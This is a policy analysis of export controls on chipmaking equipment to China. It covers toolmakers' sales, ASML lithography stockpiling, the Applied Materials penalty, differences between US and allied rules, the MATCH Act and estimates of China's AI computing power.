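A small advanced production line needs few immersion lithography machines. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 40 immersion exposures and one machine performs about 4,000 a day, that machine could process about 100 wafers a day, or 3,000 a month. A company could order a few more machines than a 28-nanometre factory needs without attracting much attention.

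### The House committee's investigation

The committee spent 11 months investigating the five toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together they have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. They gave the committee sales and customer data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee showed each company a summary of the findings before publication. It has not published the underlying documents, so outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

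The $38 billion was 39 percent of the five companies' worldwide revenue and 66 percent more than they had sold in China in 2022. State-owned companies spent $26.2 billion of it, up from $9.5 billion in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). Tokyo Electron got 44 percent of its revenue from China, the largest share of the five, while ASML and Applied Materials each got 36 percent, the smallest. The committee's total seems to include sales to the Korean-owned plants in China, so Chinese companies probably spent somewhat less than $38 billion.

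Some toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. This may explain the timing of the rise in sales, but not why Chinese companies had ordered so much.

The committee also found that five restricted Chinese companies were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers: SMIC's Beijing company, the flash-memory maker YMTC, and three firms that the committee links to Huawei (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn). But BIS added the three Huawei-linked firms to the Entity List only in December 2024, when the period was nearly over, which weakens the finding. The committee also counts companies as "restricted" if they appear only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, neither of which requires a supplier to get an export licence.

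A better measure is the toolmakers' sales to companies that were already restricted at the time. In 2024, ASML sold them $2.98 billion worth, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and the three American companies a combined $786 million. The total was about $5 billion, or 13 percent of the $38 billion. But over the three years, four of the toolmakers earned 45 percent of their Chinese revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, so many buyers evidently got their equipment before they were restricted.

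The delay is clearest in Lam Research's sales. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suggests that Lam may have replaced restricted customers with new companies doing the same work. But the new companies were building factories, so they might have placed large orders anyway.

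None of this shows that the toolmakers broke the law. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that China bought the $38 billion of equipment legally, but the committee did not examine whether the sales were legal. Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

### Stockpiling of lithography machines

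China bought 26 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024. The committee has elsewhere described these figures as shares of all DUV sales, but they exclude the simpler "dry" machines. China's share of those rose from 36 to 64 percent over the same period. Its share of ASML's revenue in 2024 was lower, at 36 percent, because the extreme-ultraviolet machines that ASML sells elsewhere cost far more.

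Combining the committee's percentages with the worldwide totals in ASML's annual reports gives an idea of how many immersion machines China received:

| Year | Sold worldwide | China's share | Implied sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |

Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. The committee sees this as stockpiling of machines just below the restricted level. Chinese buyers had reason to expect more restrictions, but China was also building many factories for older chips, which need the same machines, and sales figures do not show how many machines stood unused. Stockpiling is also hard to separate from ordinary expansion because a machine bought for a 28-nanometre line also serves as a reserve for a 7-nanometre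 one.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

The American toolmakers' dependence on China has since fallen. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives these figures from the companies' financial reports:

| Company | Revenue from China, fiscal 2025 | Share of total revenue | Share in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $8.53 billion | 30% | 37% |
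| Lam Research | $6.21 billion | 34% | 42% |
| KLA | $4.01 billion | 33% | 43% |

The committee's figures imply that Lam earned about $6.3 billion in China in fiscal 2024, so its Chinese revenue hardly changed. China's share of Lam's sales fell because Lam sold more in other countries. The companies did lose some business because of American restrictions. Applied Materials' finance chief said that the restrictions' cumulative effect was equal to about 10 percent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice as much in fiscal 2025.

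ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. That is down from 36 percent in 2024, but ASML's chief executive said that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond.

Much of the chipmaking equipment that American companies sell to China no longer comes from the United States. Direct shipments from the United States fell by 34 percent in 2025, to roughly $2 billion. Chinese customs recorded $5.7 billion of equipment made in Singapore and $3.4 billion made in Malaysia, with the Malaysian value more than doubling in a year. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA have all expanded their operations in Southeast Asia. Chip smugglers use a similar route, but a machine that Lam builds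 in Malaysia and ships to an unrestricted Chinese factory is a lawful sale. If the factory is restricted, the sale may still need an American licence, depending on the machine's American content and the foreign direct product rules.

### Two factories of one company

Suppose an unlisted Chinese company has two factories next to each other. Factory A makes 7-nanometre chips and Factory B makes 28-nanometre chips. An American supplier sells an etching machine that can be used to make either kind of chip.

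| What happens to the machine | American licence |
|---|---|
| The supplier sends it to Factory A | required |
| The supplier sends it to Factory B | not required |
| The supplier sends it to Factory B, knowing that it will go on to Factory A | required |
| The company later moves it from Factory B to Factory A | required |

The company is supposed to get a licence before moving the machine, but BIS would have difficulty detecting an unlicensed move because the machine would not cross a border and American inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit. The company could also leave the machine at Factory B and bring half-finished wafers there from Factory A for one production step. Factory B would then arguably be making advanced chips too, so further deliveries to it would need a licence, but only if somebody told the supplier or BIS.

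The memory maker CXMT, for example, is on the Pentagon's list and buys from four of the five toolmakers, while CXJD, which has the same owner, is on none of the lists and buys from all five. The committee says the two companies support each other's work. Neither was on the Entity List when the committee wrote, so whether an American supplier needed a licence depended on the memory each factory made.

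The suspended Affiliates Rule would not fix this, because an unlisted parent owns both CXMT and CXJD, and the Pentagon's list does not trigger the rule. Even without a listing, CXJD could be subject to the control on factories making advanced chips if its memory met BIS's definition of advanced.

### Huali's 7-nanometre line

The control on advanced factories depends on knowing what a factory makes, which is hard to tell while it is still being equipped. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali, the foundry business of China's second-largest chipmaker, Hua Hong, was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali's website described the factory as making 28- and 22-nanometre chips.

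According to Hindustan Times, research at Fab 6 began in 2025 with support from Chinese toolmakers, including Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023, was already using the line to prepare a design for production. Huali planned to process a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. By the rough figures above, that would take only one or two immersion machines working full-time, though the operators of a real factory would want more.

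At the time, Huali was not on the Entity List. A supplier could sell node-agnostic tools to Fab 6 without a licence if it reasonably believed the website, but would have had much more reason to apply for one if it knew about the 7-nanometre plans. The House Select Committee on the CCP warned that such a factory might already have all the tools it needed by the time Washington and its allies agreed to restrict it.

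In late April 2026, about a month after the Reuters report, the Commerce Department sent letters ordering at least a handful of equipment companies to stop certain shipments to Fab 6 and a second Hua Hong site, Fab 8a. The companies were believed to include Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a later Reuters report, says that Fab 8a was believed to be under construction. The letters were probably more useful at Fab 8a, because a factory under construction still needs most of its equipment.

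The letters removed any doubt about what the recipients knew. But such letters apply only to the companies that receive them, so Hua Hong may be able to buy similar tools from other foreign or Chinese suppliers. Chris McGuire, the former US official, called the letters "overdue and welcome" but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Those shipments matter a great deal because the toolmakers now supply so much equipment from Singapore and Malaysia.

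The letters also create the two-factory problem within Hua Hong. The reports name only Fab 6 and Fab 8a, but the group has other factories, including Fab 5, which makes chips at 40 to 55 nanometres. BIS could have put all of Huali on the Entity List, but apparently had not done so by early December, given its long halt to new listings.

### Spare parts, servicing and upgrades

Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, so a factory can depend on its supplier for years after the sale. Americans need a licence to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron work mainly under Dutch and Japanese rules. The committee says no ally has restricted all tools and services for the companies on the American lists.

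ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. The machines may still have been repaired, because most of ASML's exports to China come from the Netherlands and need no American licence.

Spare parts make the two-factory problem worse. Moving a lithography machine is a major operation, but a company could order a replacement sensor for Factory B and carry it to Factory A in a suitcase. A supplier might notice only if Factory B seemed to wear out its parts unusually fast.

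Besides repairing machines, Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML immersion machines with parts from the secondary market and hiring outside engineers to do the work on site, according to a December 2025 Financial Times report cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The upgrades reportedly improved the machines enough to sustain production of 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI. Better alignment would be especially valuable because a factory that exposes a layer several times has to place every pattern accurately.

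Upgrades of this kind are hard to control because whether a machine needs a licence usually depends on its specifications when it is exported. A factory can lawfully buy a less accurate machine and improve it later. Whether the upgrade is lawful depends on where the parts come from and who installs them. An American engineer would need a licence to work in a 7-nanometre factory, but a Chinese engineer using Chinese parts generally would not.

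Used machines fall under the same licence rules as new ones, but the seller may be a small dealer that knows much less about the buyer than ASML would. China also has restricted models that arrived before the rules changed, including some of ASML's best immersion machines. A factory that wants one may be able to buy it from another Chinese company. BIS would struggle to detect that sale, even if it needed a licence.

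Cutting off servicing would put far more of the existing equipment at risk than a ban on new sales would. *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous essay (@lithos_graphein, 2026), puts the number of advanced ASML lithography machines operating in China at about 350. This is plausible because China seems to have received about 167 immersion machines between 2022 and 2024 alone. The Senate version of the MATCH Act, a bill on equipment controls, would end servicing of the advanced ASML machines in China.

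The machines would probably not all stop at once. Factories could use stored parts, take parts from idle machines and rely on the outside engineers who already perform upgrades. But lithography machines drift out of adjustment, and 7-nanometre production tolerates little error, so advanced lines would probably have problems first.

Ending all servicing would also have a drawback for Washington, because the supplier's engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see where a machine is and what condition it is in. In its 2025 report, the committee accepts that BIS could license some servicing to protect the integrity of controlled equipment, such as certain lithography machines. At a House hearing that November, witnesses said that weak enforcement and staff shortages at BIS were already undermining the equipment controls, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export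 control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

### Components for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers often depend on foreign suppliers too. Equipment companies commonly buy half or more of their components from other firms, so a Chinese toolmaker can put foreign pumps, valves or power supplies into its own machine and sell it to a factory that cannot buy an American one.

This trade has probably grown along with the Chinese equipment industry. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Chinese toolmakers increased their share of their home market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. Naura, the Chinese supplier with the broadest range, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. These figures don't show how much of each machine is foreign, and the committee gives no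 estimate for sales of components.

Some components, such as lenses and mirrors, are much harder to obtain than others. Even ASML depends on a single company for them, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. Chinese toolmakers do not have optics of that quality, and the committee says they have turned to less efficient designs. SiCarrier's subsidiary Yuliangsheng has reportedly built a prototype DUV machine, which SMIC has been testing, but as of October 2025 no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable DUV machine.

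BIS put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it parts, but it may still be able to buy foreign-made ones. The committee wants BIS to apply the foreign direct product rule to every Chinese toolmaker on the list, and to ask the industry each year which components are critical. The annual consultation would be necessary because many components, such as vacuum pumps, are also used in other industries, and a broad ban would affect those sales too.

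### The Applied Materials settlement

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending equipment to SMIC through South Korea without a licence. BIS (2026) called the penalty its second-highest ever. The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS had not restricted them for China as a whole, so Applied could have sold the same models to many other Chinese chipmakers without a licence.

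BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how the scheme developed. In spring 2020 Applied began planning to move part of its production from Gloucester, Massachusetts, to South Korea because it expected restrictions on customers such as SMIC. On 25 September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment, including the implanters. The next day a manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December.

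Applied started building each machine in Gloucester after SMIC ordered it. It shipped the unfinished machine to Korea, along with nearly all the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested it, and Applied's Korean subsidiary sent it to China. Meanwhile, Applied sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors if it had to wait for them. Applied expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether.

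BIS charged Applied Materials with 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and two attempted ones, worth about $126 million in total. The company admitted the conduct.

Applied's trade compliance staff had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them Korean products. Customs authorities use substantial transformation to decide where a product comes from, but the test does not appear in the EAR. BIS accepted in the order that this was a misunderstanding. It decided that the machines were still American because production had begun in Massachusetts and almost all the parts had come from there. The de minimis rule covers only foreign-made items, so it did not help Applied.

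The penalty was the legal maximum, but it was less than 1 percent of Applied's annual revenue and came almost four years after the last shipment. Applied also has to complete two audits of its exports to China. If it doesn't pay or complete them, BIS can bar it from exporting for three years, which would hurt Applied much more than the penalty because it earns most of its revenue abroad. Applied said it was pleased to have settled and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without taking action, according to TrendForce.

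The order leaves other toolmakers unsure how much work they must move abroad for a machine to count as foreign. *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty*, by the American law firm Fenwick, notes that BIS rejected the company's test without setting a clear one of its own. Sending a nearly complete kit from Massachusetts to Korea is plainly not enough. But a toolmaker in Malaysia might combine a few American modules with many parts from Asia, and BIS has not said at what point that machine would count as foreign.

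## How the American, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean rules differ

The United States restricts exports of chipmaking equipment to particular countries, companies and factories. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea mainly list products, require a licence to export them to most of the world, and decide case by case whether to grant one. As a result, Dutch and Japanese companies can sometimes sell a Chinese chipmaker on the American Entity List machines that an American company could sell it only under licence.

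| | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act, EAR | EU dual-use regulation, Dutch regulation of 2023 | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Foreign Trade Act |
| Names China | yes | no | no, but exports there need individual licences | no, but exports there get fewer shortcuts |
| Names chip companies | yes, on the Entity List | no equivalent list | only a list of weapons-related concerns | no equivalent list |
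| Covers goods made abroad | yes | generally no | generally no | generally no |
| Covers servicing | yes, at advanced factories | if it involves listed software or technology | if it involves listed technology | if it involves listed technology |
| Covers parts for Chinese toolmakers | yes, broadly | only listed parts | only listed parts | only listed parts |
| Covers its own nationals abroad | yes, with exemptions | mainly for weapons-related help | mainly residents who transfer technology | yes, if they transfer listed technology |

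American rules forbid Americans to help ship the most restricted types of tool to China without a licence, even if the tool is outside American jurisdiction. But in October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so this control does not apply to an American engineer employed by ASML.

### The Dutch licensing rules

The European Union's list of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) includes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export one. Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch law doesn't ban such sales, but the government has never allowed one.

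In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people and cited in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML denied that such a machine had reached China.

DUV immersion machines were harder to control because the international definition missed them. It covered machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, and estimated the smallest feature with this formula:

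smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and K is a constant that reflects how well the factory runs the process. The best immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The international definition set K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres, just outside the limit. The Dutch government set K at 0.25 in a national regulation that took effect on 1 September 2023. With that value, the result for the same machines is 36 nanometres, which is inside the limit.

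On its own, that change would have covered nearly every modern immersion machine, so the Dutch government required a licence only for machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay error is how far one pattern is misaligned with the pattern beneath it. The requirement covered ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the NXT:1980i. The regulation also covered some deposition tools, which affected another Dutch company, ASM International.

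The Dutch regulation applies to exports anywhere outside the EU and doesn't mention China. Its effect on Chinese buyers depends on the government's licensing decisions, which are mostly confidential. ASML told investors in January 2024 that it did not expect to receive licences to ship the NXT:2000i or anything newer to China that year, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*.

In September 2024 the Dutch government raised the overlay limit to 2.4 nanometres, which brought the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i under Dutch licensing. BIS already required American licences to ship those models to advanced Chinese factories, so the change moved the licensing decision from the US government to the Dutch government. A further extension, in force since 1 April 2025, added certain measuring and inspection equipment.

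ASML still sells many DUV machines to China. In the third quarter of 2026, China accounted for 23 percent of its €8.4 billion in system sales, or about €1.9 billion, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. Nearly all of this must be DUV equipment, because ASML does not sell EUV machines there. Some is simpler equipment that needs no licence, but the Dutch government has probably also approved many sales of the NXT:1980i.

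### Japan's equipment list

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The list is broader than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make a wider range of tools. For example, Tokyo Electron sells deposition and etching machines, and Lasertec makes the equipment that inspects EUV masks, the templates for a chip's pattern.

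Japan also avoided naming China, but exporters must apply for a licence for each sale there, whereas they can get a general licence for 42 friendly countries and regions. In 2024 Japan extended its controls to scanning electron microscopes that can image the structure of advanced chips, and to some quantum computing technology. It added about a dozen more semiconductor and quantum items in 2025.

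Japan has a list of foreign organisations that might be involved in making weapons, but nothing like the US Entity List for chipmakers. If a tool is not on the control list, Tokyo Electron can generally sell it to SMIC without a Japanese licence. This helps explain how the company sold over $1 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies that the United States had already restricted.

### South Korea's strategic items

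South Korea's trade ministry publishes a list of "strategic items" under the Foreign Trade Act, largely following internationally agreed lists. Exporters may also need a "situational licence" for an unlisted item if they know or suspect that the buyer will use it for weapons. In 2023 South Korea did not announce controls to match the new Dutch and Japanese ones, although its companies make etching, deposition and cleaning machines.

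South Korea controls the transfer of knowledge more strictly. A Korean national needs permission to transfer listed technology to a foreigner, even outside the country. A separate law protects "national core technologies", which include methods of making advanced memory. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees over technology that allegedly reached the Chinese memory maker CXMT. But an engineer may still take a job in China, and a company's secrets are hard to separate from an engineer's experience.

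### The controls by product

| Product | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | licence for all of China | licence, never granted for China | licence | makes none |
| Newer immersion DUV | licence for all of China | licence since 2023, generally refused for China | licence since 2023 | makes none |
| Older immersion DUV | licence for certain companies and advanced factories | licence since 2024, often granted | licence if within the list's technical limits | makes none |
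| Etching and deposition tools | some types for all of China, most others for certain buyers | some deposition tools since 2023 | 14 types since 2023 | only types on the strategic items list |
| Inspection tools | EUV mask inspection for all of China, most others for certain buyers | some types since 2025 | EUV mask inspection since 2023, some microscopes since 2024 | only types on the strategic items list |
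| High-bandwidth memory | licence for all of China | American rule applies | American rule applies | American rule applies |
| AI processors | licence above the thresholds | American rule applies | American rule applies | American rule applies |

The last two rows are alike because BIS applies its foreign direct product rule to memory and processors without exempting any ally. It exempts allied countries only from some of its equipment controls.

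### Why there is no common list

Governments used to agree on most of these lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members decide together which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member then puts the result into its own law. The arrangement is not a treaty, and members decide on licences themselves and cannot block one another's exports. During the Cold War, Western governments used a stricter body called CoCom, in which one member could block another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

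Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to its control list, because the members decide by consensus. Russia is a member, and it has had little reason to approve new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and came under Western export controls. China is outside the arrangement, but Russia can protect Chinese buyers by withholding its consent. Even without Russia, the other 41 governments would struggle to agree on restrictions aimed at one country's chip industry, since only a few of them make the equipment and would bear the cost.

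Like-minded governments now copy one another's controls instead. In September 2024, BIS issued a rule on advanced technologies that it described as consistent with controls "implemented by international partners". In 2025 the EU added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to its common list, including items that Wassenaar had not been able to adopt. This is faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but each government chooses what to copy and when, so a Chinese buyer may have months to order from whichever country acts last.

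### The allies that BIS exempts

In December 2024 BIS extended American jurisdiction to a great deal of foreign-made chipmaking equipment. BIS tells exporters to suspect that a relevant machine is covered if it contains even one chip, because nearly every chip factory uses American tools.

BIS then excused 33 countries from most of the new licence requirements. The list includes Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. It was still in the regulations in March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*.

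BIS explained that the exempt countries belong to international export control bodies and have the authority to control the most important equipment. South Korea also meets both conditions, but it is one of only four members of Country Group A:5, a group of mostly allied countries, that are not exempt. The others are Argentina, India and Turkey. The most likely reason is that South Korea had not adopted controls like those of Japan and the Netherlands.

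South Korean suppliers therefore have an intermediate status. If a type of tool needs an American licence for every buyer in China, the Korean version needs one too, unless South Korea has equivalent controls. BIS considers the controls equivalent if the tool is on the Korean control list and the government reviews licence applications under the same policy. When the rule came out, South Korea's trade ministry said that few Korean companies made such advanced equipment.

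BIS trusted the governments of the 33 exempt countries to use their export-control authority, but it does not require their controls to be equivalent to its own. The Netherlands, for example, keeps its exemption even if it approves a sale that BIS would refuse or doesn't list the tool at all.

### One order and four suppliers

Suppose a Chinese factory is on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation, which BIS gives to companies involved in making advanced chips. The factory asks American, Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers for quotes on a deposition machine. Each non-American machine contains chips but little other American content, and none of the three allied governments has this type of tool on its export control list.

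Which rules apply depends on the type of tool and where it ships from. BIS puts some tools that are especially useful for advanced chips in category 3B993, and many ordinary ones in 3B991.

| Supplier | Ships from | Tool in 3B993 | Tool in 3B991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | American licence | American licence |
| American | Malaysia | American licence | American licence |
| Dutch | Netherlands | no licence | no licence |
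| Dutch | Singapore | American licence | no licence |
| Japanese | Japan | no licence | no licence |
| South Korean | South Korea | American licence | no licence |
| South Korean | Malaysia | American licence | American licence |

The American supplier can't avoid the American licence requirement by building the machine in Malaysia, because BIS considers where the company is based as well as where it ships from. The Dutch supplier can avoid it by shipping from the Netherlands instead of Singapore. The Korean supplier could avoid it if South Korea adopted an equivalent control, but would then need a Korean licence.

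BIS has partly addressed the unfairness to the Korean supplier by normally reviewing such applications case by case if a foreign machine that does the same job needs no American licence. The Dutch and Japanese machines meet this condition, so the Korean supplier has a reasonable argument for approval.

If the Chinese factory were not on the Entity List and made only 28-nanometre chips, none of these sales would need a licence. The differences between American and allied rules matter most when only the United States has singled out a company.

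### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allied governments a deadline to close these gaps, after which the United States would extend its own rules to their companies. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) set out the same steps on different timelines.

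| Step | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies list the equipment and factories | 60 days after enactment | 90 days |
| Agencies report to Congress on the negotiations | 90 days | 120 days |
| Deadline for allies to match American controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Law expires | no date | after five years |

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies would have eight months, which suggests negotiators chose the House deadline. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in August 2027.

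Allies would have to control exports of the most important equipment to all of China and stop sales of a much wider range of goods to selected factories. The Senate version's equipment list includes every immersion DUV machine, certain etching and deposition tools, and nearly everything in 3B993. Its list of restricted factories includes any belonging to Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC or a Chinese toolmaker. In the House version, US agencies would draw up both lists.

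The Senate also defines when China makes enough of a tool itself for a control to be pointless. Chinese suppliers would have to be able to meet 75 percent of demand in China and the other restricted countries, with tools good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would willingly use them. Few types of tool are likely to meet both conditions, since Chinese suppliers have just over a quarter of their home market, according to Hindustan Times.

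If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have several ways to restrict that ally's companies. It could remove the exemptions that BIS granted in December 2024, or restrict American components that foreign machines need to work. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, for example, makes light sources for DUV machines in California. The department could lift its controls if the ally later adopted matching ones.

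The Senate version exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China from the country-wide controls. The exemption would cover the Samsung and SK Hynix plants as long as they stayed Korean-owned, but not a new Korean plant.

The bill's harshest provision was on servicing. The Senate version defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training, and would require the US government to refuse licences for it at the restricted factories. Negotiators have since softened this provision. Eastland reports that companies like ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

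Under the softer text, BIS would have to decide how much maintenance ASML could do on CXMT's and YMTC's DUV machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that the two companies have stockpiled enough of these machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts were awaiting passage in the annual defence bill.

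### Allied and industry responses

The Dutch government has lobbied openly against the bill. Its ministers went to Washington twice within a short period, the second time in June 2026 (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 25 November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). The next day Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

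The Dutch object mainly to who would make licensing decisions under the bill. They say export controls are a national responsibility and prefer to judge licences case by case. This is a fair description of their current system, but the bill's supporters dislike the system for those same features. In its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the Washington advocacy group FDD Action says the bill "closes the allied gap" in the controls.

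Like the Netherlands, Japan has a lot to lose from the bill, though press coverage of allied opposition has focused on the Dutch. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, and Tokyo Electron depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does. South Korean toolmakers have less to lose from the end of the exemptions because they never had one. They might even welcome a requirement that their Dutch and Japanese competitors apply for the same licences.

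ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. IO+ reports that he has also warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. This seems far too high for servicing alone, since IO+ elsewhere puts the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, about 3 percent of the sales ASML expects in 2026. Dassen's figure makes more sense if ASML also lost most of its new sales in China, which IO+ says could put up to $9 billion at risk.

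ASML might also face penalties in China. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies can face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had promised to maintain a machine in Shanghai and BIS refused permission, ASML could break Chinese law by obeying the United States.

If Congress passes the bill, the Dutch government plans to ask the Trump administration not to enforce it, according to Bakolia. Sjoerdsma also said that the Netherlands and the EU would consider countermeasures. The administration might agree to the request, since it left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce. But those were BIS's own regulations, and an act of Congress would be harder to ignore.

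The administration might not have to ignore the law. Both versions let allies satisfy it with policies that have "the same practical effect" as American controls, and US officials would judge whether they do. If the Netherlands quietly refused more licences for Chinese factories, those officials could accept that as equivalent without any change to Dutch law.

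## How much computing power each route supplies

In late 2026, Chinese companies could use AI chips equal to roughly 4.5 to 6 million Nvidia H100s, including chips they rent abroad. Researchers largely agree on the amount imported lawfully, which can be traced through company accounts. Estimates of smuggling depend mainly on guesses about how much goes undetected. Published estimates put the rented share at a fifth to two-fifths of China's computing power, but researchers disagree much more about the total than about the amount rented.

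### What an H100-equivalent measures

Researchers put different chips on one scale by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both divide a chip's top speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. This usually gives about the same answer as dividing the chip's TPP by the H100's. The B300 is an exception, because BIS scores a chip at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, and the B300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers. It counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP but about 2.3 by 8-bit speed.

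Both methods ignore memory speed, an omission that matters most for the H20. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s that China bought as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but by memory speed they would equal about 1.8 million, eight times as many. The totals below therefore reflect China's capacity to train models better than its capacity to serve users.

### Lawful purchases

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had lawfully bought 460,000 H100-equivalents since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. It relied mostly on Epoch AI's sales estimates:

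| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The A100 number is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and researchers have to guess China's share. Nvidia made the other three for China, so they are easier to count.

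The estimate was made before any H200s shipped under the January 2026 rule. If all 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs that BIS had approved by May reached China, the computing power they supplied would depend on the mix of the two chips. Measured by TPP, an H200 is worth one H100 and an MI325X, with a TPP of 20,918, is worth 1.32. For work that depends on memory speed, an H200 is worth 1.43 H100s (4,800 GB/s divided by 3,350 GB/s) and an MI325X is worth 1.79. The 10 percent share in the middle row is hypothetical.

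| Chips shipped | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| All H200s | 0.88 million | 1.26 million |
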